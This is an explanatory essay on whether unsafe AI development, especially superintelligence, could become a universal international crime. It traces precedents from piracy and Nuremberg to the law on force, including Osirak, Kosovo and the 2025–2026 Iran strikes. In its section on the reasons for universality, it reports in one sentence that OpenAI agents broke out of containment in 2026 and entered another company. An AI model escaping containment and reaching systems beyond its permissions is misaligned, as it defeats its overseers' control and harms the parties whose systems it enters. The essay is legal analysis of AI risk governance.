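# Treating unsafe AI development as a universal offence against humanity

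## What makes a wrong every state's concern: from piracy to the International Criminal Court

A universal offence is a wrong that every state may act against in some way, wherever it happens and whoever commits it. Piracy is the oldest example, and genocide, war crimes and torture came later. Some writers and campaigners now want the list to include unsafe AI development, meaning work that creates a serious risk of AI that no human can control, whether or not harm follows.

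Their reason is that the harm would spread beyond the country where the work took place. They worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that if any country develops it, "every nation and every citizen is under threat". His non-profit, ControlAI, wants states to stop anyone, anywhere from creating it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot defend the country against a superintelligent system, whether the developer is inside or outside the UK. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the danger, includes a clause under which each party would give up ASI and prevent its development at home.

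As of late 2026, no treaty makes unsafe AI development an international crime, and no international court has treated it as one. That autumn, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, were still calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary from the end of October in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urged governments to agree on red lines. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thought that even an eventual agreement could take years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that states already have a duty to act based on the precautionary principle, under which governments should address severe risks without waiting for proof of how likely they are. But that duty would require governments to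 regulate, without making anyone a criminal, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concedes that outside human rights law a tribunal with jurisdiction might be hard to find.

### Piracy and the enemy of all mankind

Cicero called the pirate the common enemy of all, rather than a lawful enemy, and seventeenth-century English lawyers turned this idea into the Latin phrase *hostis humani generis*, enemy of all mankind. The legal rule is much narrower than the phrase suggests. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy as violence, detention or robbery that people on one private vessel commit for private ends against another vessel on the high seas. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try the crew in its own courts, even if the ship, crew and victims are all foreign. Lawyers call this universal jurisdiction, a state's power to try a crime that has no link to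 its territory, nationals or security.

Each term of that definition excludes something. Robbing a ship at anchor in port is not piracy in this sense. Nor was privateering, in which sailors did what pirates did but under a government licence, and which was respectable for centuries. The power to seize pirates also stops at the edge of a coastal state's own waters. When foreign navies followed Somali pirates into Somali waters from 2008, they relied on the Somali government's consent and a Security Council resolution, because the pirates' status as enemies of mankind did not itself give the navies a right to enter.

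*Joint Separate Opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* (2002) argues that piracy fell under universal jurisdiction because the international community regarded it as damaging to the interests of all. The three judges sat on the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. They granted that states had exercised this jurisdiction on the high seas, and never to make arrests inside the territory of a state that had not agreed, but they considered the location incidental and the shared harm decisive. If they are right, universal jurisdiction can also cover acts committed on land, which gives the argument about AI a starting point.

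### Nuremberg: crimes of persons, wrongs of states

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union set up the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg to try leading Nazis. The tribunal applied international criminal law to the conduct of a government. Its Charter named crimes against peace (now called aggression), war crimes and crimes against humanity. Defence counsel objected that international law binds only states, not individuals. The judges answered that people, not abstract entities, commit such crimes, and that the law can be enforced only by punishing individuals.

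Nuremberg is a weaker precedent for universal jurisdiction than its reputation suggests. The tribunal said that the four powers had done together what any one of them might have done alone. But it also based the Charter on the authority those powers held in Germany after the surrender, which made them something close to the local government. Crimes against humanity, the Charter's most original category, took half a century to become independent of other crimes. According to Higgins and colleagues, in 1945 the category covered only acts connected with aggression or war crimes, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, kept that link in 1950. By 1996 the Commission had dropped it and asked instead whether the acts were systematic or on a large scale, and whether a government, organisation or group had directed them.

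Nuremberg also left lawyers with two kinds of responsibility that are easy to confuse, individual and state. To punish a person for a crime, a prosecutor must prove what that person did and with what state of mind. A state commits a wrongful act when it breaches a duty it owes to others. It must then stop the breach and repair the harm, but it faces no criminal guilt or imprisonment. The same events can give rise to both kinds of responsibility. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, while a separate UN tribunal sent officers to prison for it. Kronberga treats the two as complementary in a study of obligations under the Genocide Convention.

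The split between individual crimes and state duties is awkward to apply to AI. A laboratory director might commit a crime even if no government had breached a duty, and a government might fail in its duty to prevent dangerous work without prosecutors being able to prove a case against anyone. The company, which owns the chips and employs the staff, does not fit easily into either category.

### Eichmann: the trial and the kidnapping

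Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and escaped to Argentina after the war. Israeli agents seized him in Buenos Aires in May 1960 and flew him to Israel, which tried him and, in 1962, hanged him. He had committed his crimes in Europe before Israel existed, but the District Court of Jerusalem in 1961 and the Supreme Court in 1962 upheld Israel's power to try him. They relied partly on the bond between Israel and the Jewish people and partly on the universal character of the crimes. Such acts, they reasoned, struck at mankind as a whole, so any state could punish them as an agent of international law.

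Argentina had meanwhile complained to the UN Security Council. In Resolution 138, of June 1960, the Council acknowledged the concern of people in all countries that Eichmann should face justice. But it declared that acts such as his abduction affect the sovereignty of a member state and could endanger international peace if repeated. It asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. No member voted against the resolution, and Israel and Argentina declared the incident closed that August.

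The Council still found that Israel owed Argentina something, although it is hard to imagine a suspect with a weaker claim on the world's sympathy or a captor with a stronger one. A state's power to try a suspect is separate from its power to seize him abroad. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, had made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. A state has wide freedom to apply its own law, in its own courts, to events abroad, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without some rule or consent that allows it. Higgins and colleagues say the same applies to the gravest crimes, so a state that has jurisdiction over an atrocity still needs permission to send its officers onto foreign soil. But they see nothing unlawful in states cooperating to bring a suspect before a court.

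The Israeli courts refused to stop the trial because of the kidnapping. They held that the kidnapping wronged Argentina, which could pursue the matter or drop it, and that it gave Eichmann no defence. So a court may lawfully try someone who was seized unlawfully, but the seizure remains unlawful. On this basis, a state that declared unsafe AI development a universal crime could indict a foreign laboratory's director, ask other governments to extradite him and arrest him if he changed planes at its airport, but it could not lawfully send agents to abduct him from his home abroad.

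### Barcelona Traction: duties to everyone

The next step came in a dispute over Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company with subsidiaries in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said held as much as 88 per cent of the shares. The ICJ (1970) rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that Spain owed its duties concerning a foreign company to the company's own state, in this case Canada, and that Belgium had no right to enforce them.

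To explain why, the judges contrasted such duties with those a state owes to the international community as a whole, called obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). They wrote that the rights involved are so important that every state has a legal interest in their protection. Their examples were the outlawing of aggression and genocide, and basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. The passage did not decide anything in the case, which was about shareholders. Many lawyers read it as a correction of the Court's 1966 ruling, which rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's challenge to South Africa's administration of South West Africa on the ground that the two states had no legal right of their own at stake.

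Later in the same judgment, however, in a passage that gets much less attention, the Court cautioned that universal human rights treaties do not give states the capacity to protect victims regardless of nationality, and that states still had to look to regional arrangements for that. Since then the ICJ has allowed such claims under particular treaties. In 2012 it let Belgium sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture, and in 2020 and 2022 it allowed The Gambia to proceed against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention. Neither claimant had to show special injury, but in both cases claimant and defendant had joined the same treaty. An ASI treaty could give its members the same kind of complaint against one another, but it would give them none against a country that stayed out.

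Any state may object to the breach of an obligation *erga omnes*. These obligations overlap with peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, from which states may not depart, even by treaty. A treaty to commit genocide, for example, would be void, and every state could protest against it. In 2022 the International Law Commission listed norms it had treated as peremptory. The list, which it called non-exhaustive, includes no norm on the making of dangerous technology. It contains the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination.

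### The Arrest Warrant case: how far a national court may reach

In April 2000 a Belgian magistrate issued an international warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert*, he was accused of giving speeches in 1998, before he took office, that incited people to attack Tutsi residents of Kinshasa, with manhunts and lynchings. Belgium's only connection to the case was that some of the complainants had fled there. The International Crimes Database's *Case concerning the Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2002* reports that nobody contested that the alleged crimes took place outside Belgium, that the suspect was neither Belgian nor in the country, and that no Belgian was a direct victim.

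In the *Case concerning the arrest warrant of 11 April 2000*, the ICJ found that Belgium had breached international law and ordered it to cancel the warrant, because a serving foreign minister is immune from foreign criminal courts. The case involved universal jurisdiction in nearly pure form, but the judges declined to rule on it. Both governments had come to prefer that the Court rule only on immunity.

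Several judges addressed the question the judgment had left open, whether the magistrate had jurisdiction in the first place. In *Separate opinion of President Guillaume*, Guillaume (2002) argued that the magistrate did not. He considered piracy the only true case of universal jurisdiction and found no universal power in international law to pursue suspects outside the prosecuting state's territory.

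Higgins and colleagues reviewed the evidence and reached a different conclusion. They found almost no national law that claimed jurisdiction without some tie to the prosecuting state. Australia and Britain, for instance, had reopened Second World War crimes only for suspects who were or had become citizens or residents. The treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and torture were also weaker evidence than their admirers supposed, because they oblige a member to prosecute or extradite an offender it finds on its territory. The three judges thought it loose to call this "universal jurisdiction", since the power covers a person who is present, for acts he committed elsewhere. But they did not treat the lack of state practice as a prohibition, because states may legislate for less than international law allows and no court had held jurisdiction without such a tie unlawful. They concluded that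 a state may choose to exercise it, even against an absent suspect, within limits.

The limits are strict. The crime must be among those the international community regards as most heinous. The prosecuting state must respect immunities and first offer the case to the suspect's own state. The prosecutor must act independently of the government, and a special circumstance must call for the case, such as a request from people related to the victims. The judges feared that without such safeguards, the fight against impunity would upset relations between states. They thought even a warrant could do harm, and compared its international circulation to a radar locking on to an aircraft.

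This opinion, by three judges, had no binding force, and states have only partly followed it since 2002. Belgium cut back its own statute in 2003, after heavy pressure from Washington over complaints against American and Israeli leaders. In 2002, the year of the judgment, Germany adopted a code that covers the core international crimes even when they have no link to Germany. A court in Koblenz used it in 2022 to convict a former Syrian intelligence officer of crimes against humanity. He was living in Germany when police arrested him, and prosecutors have won most of their convictions against people who had similarly moved to places where they could be arrested.

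### The International Criminal Court's narrower reach

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has narrower jurisdiction than Higgins and colleagues would allow an ordinary national court. Germany proposed giving it universal jurisdiction at the Rome conference of 1998, but the other states rejected the proposal. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, the court can normally act only if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the suspect is a member state's national, and the conditions for aggression are even stricter. The UN Security Council can refer other situations to the court, but any permanent member can veto a referral. The ICC must also leave a case alone if a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading countries in AI, is a member.

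The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals, and only for four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, recommends the ICC as a model for enforcing AI rules against individuals. It acknowledges that the fit is poor, because the rules would mostly bind corporations and many people would find the ICC's four crimes far more heinous than a developer's pushing at the boundaries of permitted work. Adding a fifth crime would require an amendment, which would apply only to the members that accept it.

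### Five things a universal label might mean

Calling a wrong universal can therefore promise very different things. Five of them turn up in arguments about AI, often in one breath.

| Consequence | Whom it concerns | Where the law stands |
|---|---|---|
| Any state may prosecute | The person who committed the crime | Settled for piracy; wide support, with disputes about absent suspects, for the gravest crimes |
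| Any state may complain | The state that broke the duty | Settled in principle for obligations *erga omnes* |
| States must not assist | Every other state | A special duty for serious breaches of peremptory norms |
| States may take countermeasures | The state that broke the duty | Open to an injured state; disputed for the rest |
| States may use force | The state that broke the duty | Needs a separate legal ground |

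A state's right to prosecute individuals for a wrong does not entitle it to complain against their home country. Any state may try a pirate, but the pirate's home country has breached no duty merely by having him as a citizen, so other governments have no claim against it. A right to complain does not bring a right to prosecute either. Racial discrimination is on the ICJ's 1970 list, so all states may object to it, but no one infers that a Norwegian judge can try every foreign official who practises it. A right to complain also does not guarantee that a court will hear the case. In the *East Timor* case of 1995, the ICJ agreed that peoples' right of self-determination has an *erga omnes* character, but refused to hear Portugal's claim against Australia because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction.

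The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the usual reference on the subject, forbid states to recognise or help maintain a situation that arises from a serious breach of a peremptory norm, where "serious" means gross or systematic. A government may well have standing to protest against a lesser breach, even though that breach doesn't trigger this duty. The ordinary rule against knowingly helping another state to break the law still applies.

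A duty to withhold help also does not amount to a power to retaliate. A countermeasure is a non-forcible and otherwise unlawful act, such as freezing assets that a treaty protects, that a state uses to press another to stop a breach. The articles allow the injured state to take countermeasures in proportion to the injury. Governments disagreed so sharply over whether an uninjured state may do the same on everyone's behalf that the Commission left the question open. It wrote only that such states may take "lawful measures". Western governments have since frozen Syrian and Russian state assets, and some scholars count this as practice supporting such a right, but those governments have seldom called the freezes countermeasures. The question matters for AI because a state that feared a foreign ASI project would want to act before it was injured.

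None of these permits the use of force. The same articles say that countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from force, and the UN Charter's ban has exceptions for self-defence and for action the Security Council authorises, but none based on the gravity of a crime. Even if every parliament in the world made unsafe AI development punishable anywhere, that would achieve only what is in the first row of the table.

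### The reasons for universality, and how AI development fares

Lawyers disagree about why some wrongs become universal, and the rival explanations give different results for AI.

The most common reason for treating a wrong as every state's concern is its gravity. By the size of the feared harm, human extinction, unsafe AI development would outrank every existing universal crime. But those crimes condemn something a person did or set out to do to other people. An AI developer may want only profit or new medicines, and there may be no victim by the time of the trial. The charge would have to be recklessness, which means going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk, and experts disagree sharply about the size of the risk. Even *International criminal law and the future of humanity*, which argues for a new crime of omnicide, defines it as the intentional destruction of humanity. Defenders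 of the AI analogy can reply by pointing to the history of piracy. Robbery at sea was never the wickedest thing people did to each other, and a state licence made it respectable. If piracy became a universal crime because it endangered everyone's trade, then common danger can justify that status, as wickedness does for genocide.

The explanation from place plainly does not cover AI development. Pirates operated where no state governed, so there was no local sovereign to deal with them. A large AI project has buildings, a power supply and a payroll, all under some government that can send inspectors or cut off the power. An escaped system might run on machines in many countries at once, and Miotti points to the OpenAI agents that broke out of containment in the summer of 2026 and got into another company. Such cases bear on where the damage would spread, but the development itself still takes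 place under a government.

The home state's failure to act is a more promising ground. Higgins and colleagues cite a 1994 decision in which Austria's Supreme Court accepted jurisdiction over a genocide charge because the place of the crime had no functioning legal system and no international tribunal was operating. No such collapse has occurred where frontier laboratories operate, but the laboratories' critics allege that governments are unwilling to act. A government that relies on its AI companies for wealth and military strength has a strong motive to leave them alone, and may be running the project itself. State crimes present a similar problem, since the culprits' own government is the least likely to charge them. But a home state cannot fail to enforce a prohibition that does not apply to it. The three judges' safeguards require that the case be offered to the home state, and if the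 work is legal there and no treaty forbids it, Washington or Beijing would answer that there is no case.

The remaining reason is agreement among states, and the other reasons seem to operate through it. The judges' account of piracy depended on what the international community *regarded* as damaging to all, so danger was not enough unless states had also accepted that it was every state's concern.

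States can quickly come to accept that a suspect may be tried wherever he is found. During negotiations on the 1970 hijacking convention, the British delegate said that his country did not normally accept a suspect's mere presence as a ground for trying him, but supported the rule because of the gravity of the offence. Australia, France, the Netherlands and Britain dropped similar objections before the torture convention of 1984. In both cases, though, states first agreed on what act was forbidden, which they have not begun to do for AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN that September for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, and asked for practical solutions to follow. A government can support all three without accepting that building unsafe AI is a crime.

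## Whether a universal crime permits force: the record since 1945

No treaty or court has given a state the right to attack another merely because a universal crime is under way there. States have sometimes used force against crimes or dangers that they said concerned everyone, but most claimed self-defence. Other governments condemned only some of these attacks.

### The Charter's ban and its two exceptions

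Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, forbids members to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of another state, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban covers a single air raid as well as an invasion. It does not apply when the local government has invited the foreign troops. Otherwise, a state may use force only under one of two exceptions.

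The first is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with other states, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. States acting in self-defence must report their actions to the Council, and customary law requires their force to be necessary and proportionate.

The second exception is authorisation by the Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions or, if those would not be enough, authorise military action. A resolution needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto it.

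The Council does not have to wait for an attack. Lango (2005), in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, argues that the power to "maintain" peace against a "threat" must include preventive military action, and that every member accepted this when it signed the Charter. The Council has also used the word "threat" broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, though it authorised no force.

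Lango would apply the term "threat to the peace" to the mere possession of weapons of mass destruction, even by states with no aggressive plans. He supposes that each state with biological weapons has a 1 per cent chance of causing a plague by accident. With ten such states, the chance of at least one plague is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, and with thirty it is about 26 per cent. He admits that the numbers are conjecture. But because his argument does not require hostile intent, it is closer to the worry about AI than most of the law on force is. On this reading, the UN Security Council could lawfully call a dangerous AI laboratory a threat to the peace, though the United States and China could each veto the resolution.

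When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can hold an emergency session and recommend collective measures under Uniting for Peace, a procedure it adopted in 1950. Most lawyers doubt that such a recommendation can make an otherwise illegal attack lawful.

### How close an attack must be

The usual test for striking first comes from a raid in 1837. British forces crossed from Canada into New York State at night and seized the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. They set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive and that the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

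Governments disagree about how much of the older right to act in self-defence before an attack survived the UN Charter. Some hold that Article 51 allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". Others hold that a state may also act when an attack is imminent. In 2004 a panel convened by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan took the second view, but said that a state facing a more distant danger must go to the Security Council.

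Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to come, and preventive force against a danger that may develop later. The United States tried to blur this distinction in its 2002 security strategy. Lango reports that the document proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" so that the country could act while the time and place of an attack were still uncertain. He concludes that even if the UN Charter permits pre-emptive strikes by a single state, it does not permit preventive ones.

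### Nicaragua: help for others has limits

In the early 1980s the United States mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations and armed the Contra rebels. It said it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was helping an insurgency. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached the customary rule against force.

The judges reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border could qualify, but supplying rebels with weapons did not. The victim must also declare that it has been attacked and ask for help, which El Salvador had not done in time. Lesser violence could justify proportionate countermeasures by El Salvador itself, but not forcible intervention by a third state.

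The Court also considered whether Nicaragua's human rights record could excuse the campaign. The judges wrote that the United States was free to form its own opinion of that record, but that force was not the appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights, and that mining harbours had little to do with a humanitarian purpose. So a breach of basic human rights did not create a right to attack, even though the Court had listed those rights among the duties owed to everyone. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed Security Council attempts to enforce it.

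### The duty to prevent genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 is the most promising source of a right to intervene, because its members undertake to prevent genocide as well as to punish it. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, even if they might not have been enough. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. How much the state must do depends on its influence over the likely killers, which in turn depends on distance and on political and other links.

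Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serb forces was greater than any other state's. On 14 July 1995 the European negotiator Carl Bildt pressed President Milošević about the people of Srebrenica. The Court found that the authorities in Belgrade had the means to try to stop the massacres and did nothing.

The judges then limited the duty. They wrote that every state "may only act within the limits permitted by international law", so how much a government can do depends partly on its legal position. A state that stood by bears no responsibility if the genocide never happens. The Court confined its reasoning to this treaty and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking basic norms. Anyone deriving a duty to stop dangerous AI work from the genocide cases must therefore argue by analogy.

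When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin said the aim was to protect people from "genocide" by the government in Kyiv. Ukraine went to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the claim was false and that the Genocide Convention gave Russia no right to invade because of it. Russia did not attend the hearing but sent the court a document. Although Putin had cited genocide to justify the invasion, Russia wrote that its operation rested on Article 51 of the UN Charter and that the Convention could not provide a legal basis for any military operation.

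In its order of 16 March, the International Court of Justice (2022) said that if a party to the Genocide Convention believes another is committing genocide, it may call on the UN, bring a case before the Court, approach the other government directly or work through a regional organisation. The judges had seen no evidence to support Russia's allegation against Ukraine, and found it "doubtful" that the Convention authorises one state to use force on another's territory to prevent or punish an alleged genocide. They ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them. The vote for the order was thirteen to two, with the Russian and Chinese judges against (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022).

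*On the Controversial Illegality of the Unilateral Use of Force* reads too much into "doubtful" when it interprets the word as a "yellow light" for states that want to stop a genocide by force. The judges used the word in an urgent interim order, a stage at which they avoid final rulings on law, and they repeated the limit from 2007 in the same order.

The 2024 judgment makes that reading even harder to defend. The International Court of Justice (2024) held that a state cannot rely on its duty to prevent genocide to go beyond what other rules of international law permit. But the Court also decided, by twelve votes to four, that it could not hear Ukraine's complaint about the invasion itself. Ukraine had sued only under the Genocide Convention, and those other rules, including the ban on force, lie outside it. Even if Russia had invoked genocide in bad faith, that would not have breached the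 Convention. The case continued only on Ukraine's request for a finding that it had committed no genocide.

On this reasoning, a treaty that obliged its members to prevent ASI would not permit them to bomb a laboratory. But if one member bombed another on the basis of a false claim about AI, the victim might be unable to sue under the treaty unless its drafters had included a limit on force.

### Osirak, 1981

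On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting operation. Israel called the raid self-defence. It said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and considered itself at war with Israel, and that bombing the reactor once it was fuelled would have spread radiation over Baghdad.

The UN Security Council disagreed. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned Israel's attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council gave weight to Iraq's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) finding that its inspection rules had been satisfactorily applied there. Israel had not joined the treaty.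 The resolution also affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

The closest precedent for a preventive strike on a laboratory is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the UN Security Council unanimously condemned. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and the American ambassador said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, hardly any government protested. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, which made it harder for others to complain on its behalf.

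### Kosovo and the responsibility to protect

From March to June 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop the persecution of ethnic Albanians in its province of Kosovo. The Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace in the region but had not authorised force, and Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution that did. Britain argued that force was lawful as an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, and Belgium made a similar case in court. The United States listed its reasons for acting without endorsing a legal doctrine, and Germany stressed that the campaign should set no precedent.

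Russia proposed a resolution condemning the bombing as a flagrant breach of the Charter. It failed by twelve votes to three, with only Russia, China and Namibia in favour. Five of the twelve votes against came from NATO members, and a vote against condemning an act does not make it lawful, although defenders of intervention sometimes count the result as approval. The following year the Group of 77, then more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the Charter.

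Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members, claiming among other things that the bombing was itself genocide. The ICJ expressed deep concern about the use of force but never ruled on whether the campaign was legal, because it found it lacked jurisdiction. *Declaration of Vice-President Gevorgian* quotes the court's preliminary view that the bombings did not appear to involve the intent against a group that genocide requires.

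In 2005 world leaders tried to settle the matter at a UN summit by adopting the responsibility to protect, under which each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They declared their states ready to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government manifestly failed to protect its population. They did not give individual states a right to act without the Council.

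The Council used this language in 2011, when it authorised states to protect civilians in Libya by "all necessary measures" short of occupation. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. After the NATO-led campaign had helped overthrow the government, Russia and China complained that the campaign had gone far beyond the mandate, and they later vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria. The episode made permanent members warier of authorising force to prevent a crime when they could not control how others would use that authority.

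### Somali pirates: force by permission

Piracy is the crime most likely to carry an automatic right to use force, but foreign navies still needed permission to enter Somali waters. The Security Council gave it in a June 2008 resolution, with tight conditions. The permission lasted six months and covered only states that were working with the Somali government and whose names that government had given the UN in advance. In December the Council extended the permission to operations on land, and in 2012 a European Union helicopter fired on pirate supplies on a Somali beach.

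Several Security Council members feared that the arrangement would become a general rule, so the resolutions state that they apply only to Somalia and create no customary law. The Council renewed the permission for more than a decade before it lapsed in 2022. It caused little controversy among governments because the Somali government had agreed and every permanent member wanted the shipping lanes open.

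### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. It called Iran's nuclear programme an imminent threat to Israel's existence and cited the continuing conflict between the two countries. On 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. It told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon.

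Critics replied that an attack was not imminent. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes that the US Director of National Intelligence had testified that March that Iran was not building a weapon. Defenders answered that a state facing a nuclear enemy might have only one chance to act, and that Israel could not wait until a bomb was ready. Their argument would allow force when the last chance to prevent an attack is about to pass, even if the attack itself is not imminent, which is a much looser test than Webster's.

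Other states were divided. The Group of Seven affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. President Macron of France said that the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared their aim. Russia and China condemned the strikes, and in July the BRICS group, to which both belong, called the attacks a breach of international law. The Security Council did not adopt a condemnation like the one it adopted in 1981.

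Part of the difference is that the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its inspection duties the day before Israel attacked, whereas in 1981 the agency had vouched for Iraq's compliance. Another part is that the United States had joined the bombing and held a veto.

A larger attack followed on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Center for International Policy, France, Germany and Britain called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them. The Center warns that the reasoning behind the strikes has "no limiting principle", since it would apply to any state that a powerful neighbour suspects will develop a threatening capability. Several governments could already describe a rival's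 AI programme in those terms.

The ban on force may still stand, however. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks it but justifies its conduct by appealing to an exception. In June 2025 both attackers invoked self-defence, and neither claimed a general right to destroy dangerous technology. But if enough governments accept claims of self-defence against distant dangers, the meaning of self-defence will widen.

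### Drug boats and Caracas: a criminal label with lethal force

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom the US government described as drug traffickers from a Venezuelan gang. By the end of the year, strikes there and in the eastern Pacific had killed more than a hundred people. The government published little evidence about who was on the boats.

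The Trump administration had designated several cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, and it told Congress in the autumn that the United States was in an armed conflict with them. On that view, the crews were combatants whom the military could kill without trying to arrest them. Officials added that drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and that the strikes were self-defence. They also argued the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits military action without Congress's approval, did not apply because the boats could not endanger American forces. The Center for International Policy says the administration presented the strikes as law enforcement to avoid that statute. That description is hard to reconcile with the claim of armed conflict, and the rules on killing in law enforcement are very different from those in armed conflict.

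Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that the strikes violated human rights law and called for them to stop. Many specialists agreed. They argued that smuggling drugs is a crime but not an armed attack, and that a cartel becomes a party to a war only if it is organised enough to fight one and does so with some intensity. Outside war, officers may kill only as a last resort to protect life. The criticism grew stronger after reports that the first operation had included a second strike, on survivors clinging to the wreck, because attacking shipwrecked people is unlawful even in war.

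Calling an offence a universal crime gives states less legal authority to use force than people who use the term suppose. Under the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking, a navy that suspects a foreign vessel of trafficking needs permission from the state where the vessel is registered before boarding it. Even against pirates, a navy is supposed to make arrests and leave the punishment to a court.

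The US government then used the same language for an operation on land. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US prosecutors had charged with drug offences. The Center for International Policy reports that the raid killed dozens of people and that President Trump's government described it as law enforcement. The Center also reports that the administration relied on a 1989 Justice Department memorandum, which claims that domestic law does not require a president to obey the UN Charter. That argument could be a defence in an American court, but it does not address whether the raid violated Venezuela's rights under international law.

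The Security Council declared after the 1960 kidnapping of Eichmann that such acts infringe sovereignty. It met in emergency session after the Caracas raid, but no member proposed a resolution because the United States would have vetoed it.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

The best argument for intervention without permission is that obeying the rules can allow mass killing to continue. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered perhaps 800,000 people in about a hundred days while the Security Council cut its peacekeeping force. Lango points out that the peacekeepers, who were in the country before the genocide began, could use force only in self-defence. With wider orders, they might have seized some of the machetes that importers were bringing in. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended Khmer Rouge rule in 1979, and the General Assembly responded by calling for foreign troops to leave. According to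 this argument, a legal system that treats a rescue like a conquest protects the killers' government.

Some lawyers answer this by reading Article 2(4) narrowly. They say a short rescue mission takes no territory and leaves the state independent, so the ban does not cover it. But smaller states wanted the Charter to mention territory and independence as an extra assurance, and the ICJ rejected a similar argument in 1949. Britain had swept Albanian waters for mines without consent after explosions damaged two of its destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The judges said that such a right of intervention had led to serious abuses and that powerful states would be the ones to use it.

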